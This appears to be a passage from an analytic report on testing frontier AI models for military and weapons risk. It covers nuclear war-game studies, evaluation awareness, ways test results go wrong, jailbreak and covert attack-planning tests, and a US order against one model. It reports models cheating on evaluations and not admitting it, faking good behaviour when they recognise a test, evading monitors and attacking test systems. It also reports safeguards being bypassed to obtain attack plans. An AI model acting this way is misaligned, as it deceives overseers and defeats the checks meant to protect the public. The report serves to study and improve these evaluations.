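The unmodified model took about six nuclear actions over its ten runs, and with the de-escalation instruction it took none. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. One small model is weak evidence for that conclusion, though they argue that larger models with more safety training should be easier to control. They also acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, which means a model could have scored very well by surrendering on the first day.

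The wording of a prompt can make a model's answers more aggressive as well as less. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. Varying the country and the wording produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased DeepSeek's rate of nuclear threats or use by 8.3 percentage points. The rate rose by about 4 points for two other models and did not change significantly for the remaining five.

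In the escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Almost all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers. The country being advised affected the rate more than the wording did. The average rate was 31 per cent when models advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias, because countries' nuclear doctrines differ.

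The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, and two officers ask it the same question, there is a 32 per cent chance that only one of them will get that recommendation. Consistency alone does not show that a model is safe, though, since Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

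In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers, responding to each other over many turns. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The table shows how often each model reached each of four levels of escalation.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
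|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages in the last column are based on only 14 appearances per model, counting both sides when a model played itself, so 14 per cent is two cases and 7 per cent is one. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. In both of GPT-5.2's cases, the model had chosen something less extreme, and a random "accident" built into the game turned it into all-out war.

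The use of tactical nuclear weapons is harder to dismiss, because it was common for all three models. None of them chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in all games with one. Deadlines seemed to matter, but Payne notes that they came with particular scenarios, so something else about those scenarios could be responsible. Every game also ended with a winner and a loser, which may have made concessions less attractive than they would be to a real government.

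### Whether simulated choices predict advice to officers

None of these experiments had a model advising a real officer. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The more realistic danger is therefore that a model shapes the options a commander sees. A war game in which the model is the commander measures that danger only indirectly.

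There is also direct evidence that models answer differently when they are told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. Half of the 12,800 prompts began with a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. This sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and it lowered the rating for every model. The reasons behind the ratings also seemed to change. The chance of winning had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models without the added sentence, but when it was included, civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 of the 20.

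Chupilkin doesn't think this proves deception, but it does mean that a model that reassures a buyer in an obvious safety test may behave differently in a headquarters. The version without the sentence is probably closer to real use, though a model might recognise a tidy fictional crisis as a test without being told.

Multiple-choice tests can also make models look more hostile than they would in a normal conversation. Several models in the nuclear benchmark refused to cooperate on arms control most of the time when they could answer only yes or no. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of the prompts with a "none of the above" option, models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Jensen and colleagues describe their test as "not an approximation of use" and recommend testing each finished system separately, with its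 own instructions, documents and tools.

It still seems fair to use simulations as a screen. A model that does badly needs further testing or a narrower role, though a good result isn't enough for an officer to trust it. Studies with very different designs have found that models differ a lot from one another and that small changes in a prompt can alter their choices. Both of the 2026 nuclear studies found that models threaten to use nuclear weapons more often than they use them. Evidence comparing models with people is limited, but Jensen and colleagues cite a US–China war game by Lamparth and colleagues in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

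An uplift study of military advice is still missing. Researchers could give staff officers the same fictional crisis, let a random half of them consult the model, and have other officers judge the decisions without knowing who had used it. This would show whether officers catch a model's omissions and bad suggestions or pass them on. Military exercises already bring these officers together, so the extra cost might be modest.

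### The charge of borrowed safety language

None of the tests described here has an agreed pass mark. Jensen and colleagues say they don't establish how consistent a model should be. Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, see this as part of a wider failing they call "safety revisionism". They argue that AI developers use terms from safety engineering, such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", without the standards of proof that gave them meaning. In engineering, a safety case has to show that a system meets an accepted limit on risk in a specified use, so a developer can't make one without specifying both the use and the limit.

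Khlaaf and Myers West also object to who sets the limits. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risk and public institutions should decide how much is acceptable. AI companies now do both, and Khlaaf and Myers West believe that talk of an arms race with China helps them do so without being held to account. Anthropic, for example, reworded its own threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

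The strongest objection to the engineers' standard is that it can't be applied to much of what these models do. A failure rate requires a definition of failure and a description of normal use, and nobody has either for "advise the staff". Armies already depend on human advisers, who have no certified failure rate. On this view, tests should measure whether officers do better with the model than without it. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a yardstick because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason to examine the kinds of mistakes as well as their number, but the comparison can still help a commander decide whether to use the model.

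The criticism is also weaker when applied to misuse tests, because testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability without measuring a failure rate. But it does apply when a developer treats finding no such ability as proof of safety.

The critics seem to be right about narrow military jobs. If officials decided that a guided drone must not hit the wrong vehicle more than once in 1,000 launches, testers could check this much as engineers check an emergency valve. They would need about 3,000 simulated launches without that mistake, plus enough real flights to show that the simulation can be trusted. Computers could run the simulations quickly, so officials have little excuse for not setting a limit. Open-ended advice has no comparable limit, and an army would do better to use models only for work that an officer has the time and knowledge to check.

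### Verifying another country's models

Even an army that tests its own models well is at risk from a rival that doesn't, because the rival's model might escalate a crisis by mistake. Both sides could therefore benefit from an agreement on testing or on keeping humans in charge of certain decisions. Each would want to verify that the other was complying.

Nuclear arms control worked partly because inspectors had something to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, although the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Satellites could also be used to watch for large equipment. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, say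 AI has no equivalent measurement. Research on the inner workings of models is not yet good enough to produce evidence that experts on both sides would accept.

Counting doesn't work for software, because anyone with access can copy a model in minutes and store the copy on a few drives. A count of warheads is meaningful because each one takes scarce material and a large industry to make, so the total changes slowly. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of a model's file and later confirm that nobody had changed it, but the fingerprint wouldn't show what the model can do or whether the army was using a different one. The owner could also change the model's behavior after the inspectors left by giving it new instructions or connecting it to new tools. Inspectors would learn much more by running the model, but they might also learn how to fool it in a war.

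Fujimoto and Benz add that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built nuclear weapons, and that AI may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. Nuclear arms control has itself weakened, since New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

Some researchers put more faith in deterrence. Under a 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would sabotage any rival that tried to dominate the others through AI. They would still need much of the same verification to detect the attempt. Governments could also monitor the large computing centres used for training, which are easier to find than files. But this wouldn't reveal what a model was for, and it would miss small military models like those Ukrainian forces use.

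Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for binding limits and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. Other researchers they cite want governments to be more open about the autonomous weapons they plan and deploy, and to agree on how to define levels of autonomy. Rivals could also run the same set of crisis scenarios on their own models and exchange the results. Each would have to trust that the other had tested the model its officers actually use, but even an unverified exchange might help a government notice a problem in its own system.

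## Checking whether a test result can be trusted

The same few faults can make a test result unreliable in any weapons domain. Testers may fail to draw out the model's full ability, ask questions it has already seen, or choose a test that every good model passes. The model may recognise that it is being tested, the graders may make mistakes, and the developer may release a different system from the one tested. Readers can detect most of these faults if the evaluator publishes enough data.

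### Getting too little out of the model

Weak elicitation often results from a small token budget. Long runs are expensive, so evaluators limit how many tokens a model may use and count an unfinished run as a failure. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect on cyber tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80 per cent chance of completing tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance of completing tasks that take about 14 hours. The larger budget also made progress look about 60 per cent faster, because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones.

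If a model's score is still rising when the testers stop, the token budget was too small. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) plotted scores against tokens used on seven benchmarks in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. On UK AISI's capture-the-flag challenges, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds. On a set of medical questions, raising the limit from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added only 0.3 points. UK AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit. Small budgets therefore probably lower scores more on cyber tests than on written biology tests.

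More attempts also raise scores. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit further answers and counted the best one, scores rose by 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, the gain was 25 points if the testers told the model whether each answer was right and 9 points if they didn't. An attacker gets that feedback automatically when trying out an exploit, but not when writing a plan for a biological attack.

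A limit on tool use that suits most models may be too low for one of them. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), most models stopped solving new cyber tasks after about 50 tool uses, while the cheap DeepSeek V4 Flash was still solving more after 800. Better tools can help a weak model too. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models built scaffolding for a weaker one, and the weaker model's score rose in all 72 runs, though the tasks were about working out what other people believe. Further training can also improve performance. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), it closed between 24.7 and 38.8 per cent of the gap on chemical weapons tasks between four weaker open models and a leading closed model under one scoring method, and more under another.

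The remedy is to test at several token budgets and publish the success rate at each, ideally up to the point where it stops rising. According to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a run limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. But the success rate rises by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubles, so each further gain costs about twice as much as the last.

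A model can also fail at an early step and never reach the one the test is meant to measure. Claude Mythos Preview at first failed the industrial range, Cooling Tower, but UK AISI reports that it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure was poor evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. Starting some runs further along the attack would have tested that skill directly.

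### Questions the model has seen, and tests that are too easy

Contamination happens when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, sometimes by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrected a statement that the company had trained only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. Anthropic had also trained on the public test questions. The published scores came from a separate set that Anthropic hadn't trained on, so the mistake didn't invalidate them.

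The usual sign of contamination, where a model has seen test questions in training, is a much better score on old public questions than on new ones of the same kind. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned about contamination and built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed software flaws. Astra scored 39 per cent on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Some of the drop may be because the new flaws are harder to exploit. Testers could check by giving both sets to a model that finished training before either was public.

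Tests of behaviour can also be misleading if training has fitted the model to their wording. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that METR caught Claude Opus 4.6 faking good behaviour on reworded versions of some published test prompts but not on the originals. METR took this as a sign that training had fitted the model to the original wording. Rewording the prompts exposed the problem, and keeping some test sets private would help prevent it.

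A test is saturated when the best models pass nearly everything, so it can no longer separate them. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview completed the institute's six longest narrow cyber tasks every time, even with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens. The longest of those tasks takes an expert about 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate probably extrapolates beyond the suite's tasks. UK AISI keeps the low limit because without it models succeed too often for the institute to calculate a time. The limit also lets the institute compare models over time, but the results understate what all of them can do.

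If a test has become too easy, testers can make it somewhat harder by adding active defenders to a cyber range, as *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) did, or by including several levels of difficulty. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges in Irregular's most basic set at least once, but none at Irregular's Elite level.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test might hide an ability or behave better than usual. It might also behave worse if it infers that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

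*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of tests and real conversations and asked them which were tests. Given one record of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest closed model from each developer did better than its predecessors. The exact figures depend on the method, since a set of questions that works well on one model can work badly on another. In a side experiment, all six models rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most realistic.

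These figures show only that models can recognise tests when someone asks them to. The evidence on whether recognition changes behaviour is mixed. Chupilkin found that telling models about a test made them much less willing to start a war. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that remarked on being tested behaved much the same. Both findings could be right, because being told about a test may influence a model more than its own passing remark does. In another study, described in *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, rewriting prompts to look more like real use made 2025 models less deceptive, so tests can also make a model look worse than it is.

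Evaluators often check a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test, but this method misses some cases. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview and found signs of recognition in 7.6 per cent of the turns in its behaviour tests, mostly without a mention in the written reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw so much recognition in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

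Two results for GPT-6 Astra show how hard behavioural tests are to interpret. OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks, along with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. Yet in UK AISI's simulations of attacks on software suppliers, Astra behaved worse than its predecessors. Astra's behaviour may depend on the situation, or it may have recognised that OpenAI was testing it. OpenAI acknowledges that such recognition limits what its alignment results can show.

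The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. Small touches such as typing errors make models less likely to recognize a test. OpenAI has built tests from real user conversations, with identifying details removed, and models could barely distinguish them from ordinary use. An army could similarly build tests using papers from past staff exercises. Li and colleagues also want evaluators to publish a recognition score beside each safety result, so that readers know which results to doubt.

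### Mistakes in marking

When successes are rare, even a small error rate in grading can make most of the reported successes false. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds in 10, and an automatic grader wrongly passes 2 per cent of the failures. The grader will report about 30 successes, and about 20 of them will be false. Having people check every reported success would remove the false ones. To find successes that the grader missed, they also have to read a random sample of the attempts it marked as failures.

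Cheating makes scoring harder, because a model can get the right answer in a way the test was meant to forbid. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with skills the test wasn't designed to measure. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several long tasks, so the 95 per cent interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

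UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat and that the models didn't reliably admit it afterwards, so asking a model whether it cheated isn't enough. GPT-5.4 tried in 14.1 per cent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The institute uses another model to flag suspicious runs, and its staff read the transcripts before it publishes a capability score. It knows of no successful cheating in its published results, but careful cheating could escape both checks.

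### The version that people will use

Claude Fable 5's filters pass some questions to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the score on an independent test of graduate-level science was 93 per cent if the testers accepted the weaker model's answers and 56 per cent if they counted those questions as failures. The higher score measures the two models together and the lower one measures Fable 5 behind its filters, so neither shows what Fable 5 could do without the filters.

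The right version to test depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

| Question | Version to test |
|---|---|
| What could someone do with stolen or published weights? | Reduced safeguards, with further training |
| What could a member of the public do? | The released product, with its filters on |
| What could a vetted user do? | The trusted-access version |
| Can an army rely on it? | The installed copy, with its own tools and instructions |

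OpenAI's exploit results for Astra came from a version with restricted cyber access, not the default product. For the default product, they can serve only as a guide to what its safeguards have to hold back.

Even two versions of a model with the same name can differ. The later version of Mythos Preview that solved Cooling Tower also completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. The improvement on The Last Ones alone isn't convincing, since two equally able versions would produce a gain at least that large about 18 per cent of the time. Evaluators should therefore identify the exact version they tested, and the developer should list what it changed before release.

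### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model has the same chance, p, of succeeding in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no success in n runs is then (1 − p)^n. If no run succeeds, the highest p compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For more than about 30 runs, 3/n is a close approximation.

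| Runs with no success | Highest compatible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 60 | 5% | 92% |
| 300 | 1% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

Ten test runs without a failure give almost no assurance against an attacker who can try 50 times without being caught. The same arithmetic applies to users who rely on a model's advice. If a model gives dangerous advice 5 per cent of the time, a headquarters that consults it 50 times has a 92 per cent chance of receiving such advice at least once.

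At $10 a run, 3,000 runs would cost about $30,000 for a single task. Few evaluators could afford that for hundreds of tasks, so it makes sense to spend the money on the tasks whose results are least certain. UK AISI has published a tool, optstop, that stops a test once its estimate is precise enough.

Repetition can't correct a mistake that affects every run. If the instructions are wrong or a tool is broken, 3,000 failed runs may be no more informative than ten. Averaging results across different tasks can also mislead. If a model solves one particular task out of 60 every time and never solves the others, its average success rate is under 2 per cent, but an attacker who needs only that task will succeed every time.

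A test's result also depends on how many successes it requires. McFadyen and colleagues treat a task as within a model's reach only if the model succeeds in at least two of five runs, which sensibly excludes flukes when the aim is to track progress. In a misuse test, however, one genuine success is enough to show that the ability exists, and a model that succeeds in 20 per cent of runs would fall short of the two-in-five standard about 74 per cent of the time.

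### Several models working together

Evaluators usually test one model at a time, but an attacker can combine several. Suppose an attack has two steps. One model succeeds at the first step 90 per cent of the time and at the second 10 per cent, while another model has the reverse success rates. Either model alone completes the attack 9 per cent of the time. Using each for the step it does well raises that to 81 per cent.

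Tools can also make up for a model's weaknesses. A model that is bad at arithmetic can use a calculator, and a model that loses track of a long task can use a program that keeps notes. Developers should therefore test a new model alongside the models and tools that attackers already have, at least on the steps where it does best. They can't try every combination, and a test of the full system can also go out of date if somebody publishes a useful tool the week after release.

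### When to test again

A change to the model's weights is the clearest reason to retest, but small updates don't always need the full set of tests. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on GPT-5 for the dangers METR was assessing, partly because OpenAI hadn't made risky changes to the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it could do in the world. This approach works if someone also periodically checks the total change, since many small updates can add up to a large one.

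Changes around the model can also make test results out of date. In August 2026 Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards to reduce false alarms, which cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. Even if the weights stayed the same, earlier tests of the safeguards no longer described the product. New tools, internet access or a new group of users can have the same effect.

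The threat can change even if the product doesn't. If the price of tokens falls by 90%, an attack that used to cost $1,000 costs $100, and a budget that seemed extravagant during testing becomes realistic. Incidents can also show that the original assessment was too confident. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after developers disclosed how models had behaved during cyber evaluations.

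### A checklist for reading a published result

- Which exact version did the evaluators test, and were its safeguards on?
- What tools, tokens and attempts did it have, and was the score still rising at the limit?
- Could the model have seen the questions during training?
- Did any model or person score much higher or lower, so that the test can tell them apart?
- How often did the model recognise the test, and how did the evaluators check?
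- Who marked the answers, and did anyone read the transcripts for cheating and missed successes?
- If there were no successes, how many runs were there, and how many attempts could a real attacker make?
- What has changed since the test, including other models and tools that people could use with this one?

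## Testing the safeguards and deciding on release

Deciding whether to release a model requires estimating how much its unrestricted help would benefit an attacker and how many attackers would get that help. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of online fraud. With today's tools, 1 per cent succeed, and with unrestricted help from a new model, 3 per cent would. Releasing the model without safeguards would add about 20 successful frauds a year. If safeguards kept nine in ten of these people from getting the help, the release would add about two. If the model instead raised the success rate to 21 per cent, the safeguards would have to stop 99 in 100 people to keep the increase at about two.

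Developers don't have figures this good, so they use capability thresholds instead. If a model is clearly below the threshold, its safeguards matter less. If it is above the threshold, or the testers can't tell, the developer has to show that the safeguards are good enough, limit who gets the model, or delay the release. The decision also depends on how severe the harm would be, since two extra frauds may be tolerable but two extra biological attacks are not.

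| Option | When it makes sense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open release, including the weights | Even a retrained copy gives attackers little extra help | Nobody can undo it |
| Release with stronger safeguards | The model has, or may have, a dangerous ability, but bypassing the safeguards is slow and expensive | Someone may find a bypass later |
| Release to selected users | The ability is too dangerous for the public but useful to defenders or researchers | A vetted user may misuse the model or lose control of an account |
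| Delay | Tests are unfinished, safeguards need work, or defenders need time to fix flaws | A competitor may release something similar |
| No release | No available restriction reduces the risk enough | Thieves may steal the weights, and the developer may still use the model itself |

A developer can combine these options, for example by delaying a model, then giving the public a restricted version and selected users a fuller one. Even a model that stays inside the company may need safeguards. OpenAI encrypted its stored copies of GPT-6 Astra, and staff could not use the model internally until it had passed a set of behaviour tests.

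### What safeguard tests measure

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get a harmful answer. When OpenAI tested attempts to bypass cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

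Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from refusals or keep repeating the same bad idea. OpenAI therefore also runs a stricter test in which an attacking program adapts to the model's answers. The program gets n attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is the better measure for weapons, because one useful answer may be all an attacker needs.

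Attacking programs wrote OpenAI's fixed test prompts to beat its earlier models, so those models were bound to look bad in comparison with newer ones. Half the prompts came from a program that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra, so that half is a fairer check of whether Astra can resist an unfamiliar attacker.

OpenAI ran these prompts on the model alone, whereas the product also has classifiers. If a classifier independently missed 5 per cent of harmful requests, both layers would fail on about 0.4 per cent of attempts (0.085 × 0.05). But requests that get past the model may also be more likely to get past the classifier. If the classifier missed half of those requests, the combined failure rate would be about 4 per cent, ten times as high. Testers therefore have to attack the whole product, because they can't safely multiply the failure rates of the separate layers.

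Evaluators can measure how hard a bypass is to find by counting the hours experts spend looking for one. Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its own teams, the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

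Suppose the total was 3,000 hours. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, finding none in that time is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a rate of up to one per 1,000 hours. After release, 1,000 people trying for an hour each could put in 1,000 hours in an evening. Most of them would be less skilled than the testers, though a few might be better. Anthropic thinks people will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. It aims to make them very hard to find and to catch the people who use them, and it keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to help with this.

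**Time to detection** matters because a safeguard that fails to prevent misuse can still cut it short. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (财联社, 2026), OpenAI designed its internal monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. The quickest attack on UK AISI's Zero Energy range took more than five hours, so a 30-minute alert could leave plenty of time to stop a similar attack.

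But the 30 minutes are a design target, measured only from when the system notices something. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) admits that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. An average detection time that left out undetected cases would be misleading.

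### Cisco's tests of 15 models

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models for Cisco, a technology company that sells AI security products. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made a total of 6,986 attacks across the models in longer conversations, where the attacker could respond to the model's replies. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model | Single prompts | Longer conversations |
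|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Range for all 15 models | 2.2–64.9% | 7.9–88.3% |

On single prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look almost equally safe, but in conversations GPT-5.4 failed about twice as often. Some models did better in conversations than on single prompts; for Amazon's Nova Lite, the gap was 35 percentage points. In conversations, attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 45 percentage points less often with its reasoning mode on. Conley and Chang want someone to review any model whose single-prompt and conversation scores differ by more than 15 points, which would have applied to eight of the 15 models.

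The results are a poor guide to weapons risk because they cover every kind of forbidden content, and the single-prompt failures were concentrated in areas such as hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. Cisco also tested the models without the filters used in a finished product. The conversation scores are less precise than the number of attacks suggests, because each model had only about 97 conversations, with nearly five attacks in each, and attacks within one conversation are probably related.

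The Next Web blurred this by linking the 88 per cent to questions about biological weapons in its headline, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. The article also describes a separate demonstration in which Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The demonstration shows that the safeguards had gaps, but not how often they fail or whether the information would have helped anyone build a weapon.

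### The GAO's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, looked specifically at attack planning. In spring 2026 it secretly tested the four most widely used chatbots (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini). It randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electricity grid.

All four chatbots produced a workable attack plan in less than 12 hours, according to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). Investigators checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Every chatbot's safeguards reacted at some point, for example by refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators persisted and got past them every time.

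ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) notes that the GAO ran the test only once per chatbot and didn't disclose which chatbot produced which plan. The results therefore can't be used to rank the four companies. But all four attempts succeeded, and if the chatbots had the same failure rate, it would have to be at least 47 per cent for this result to have even a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Each attempt involved up to 12 hours of work by an investigator, so the figure isn't comparable with Cisco's.

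Tests that count individual responses give different results. ASIS International, a security industry association, describes a test of ten chatbots by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Eight helped would-be attackers in more than half of their responses. Claude was one of the two that usually refused, and it discouraged the user in 76 per cent of responses. Yet Claude was among the four chatbots that gave the GAO a workable plan. A high refusal rate probably stops many impulsive users, but it protects much less against someone willing to spend a day on the task.

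The GAO had no comparison group working without a chatbot, so it didn't measure uplift. The companies told the GAO they had improved their safeguards since the spring. Both scenarios involved conventional weapons, which neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's capability thresholds cover.

### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 protections switched on. The company could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it hadn't established that it had. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's small trials of written attack plans, and the company treated the remaining uncertainty as a reason for more protection. This was a sensible use of weak evidence, because classifiers aimed at a few weapons topics have little effect on most customers.

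Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview much more tightly in April 2026. It cited a leap in hacking ability and gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. Cisco's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Defense* (2026) describes how working with Mythos Preview and an OpenAI cyber model led the company to change its assessment of near-future threats.

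Outside evidence, including the model's success on UK AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, partly supported the decision. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Defenders got a head start of about two months. On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with stronger safeguards.

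### The order against Claude Fable 5

Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. A US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic shut off both models for everyone to make sure it complied.

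**The official reasons** came mostly through the press. The letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official also said the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* relays these remarks and says the bypass report apparently came from Amazon.

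The legal basis was export control. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. In the letter, the department cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, and a law allowing interim controls on emerging technology. But the letter applied to foreigners from every country, and the department didn't explain in it which military intelligence uses the models would serve.

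It is also unclear whether using a chatbot counts as an export. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released" to them. Someone who uses Fable sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or code. The government has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

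Commerce could reply that a rival could collect enough of a model's answers to train an imitation. Harvard Law Review doubts this argument would succeed, because the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country excludes a program's compiled form, even though a skilled person can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the original code from it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June makes a similar argument against the order.

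Anthropic objected mainly to the standard of evidence. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic argued that if this were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything.

Other critics objected to the process. Transformer accepts that the government may need the power to block dangerous models, but calls this use of it arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the order came ten days after Executive Order 14409 called for classified testing, before the government could have set that testing up. It also mentions suspicions that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon influenced the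 order, though allies of the administration deny this.

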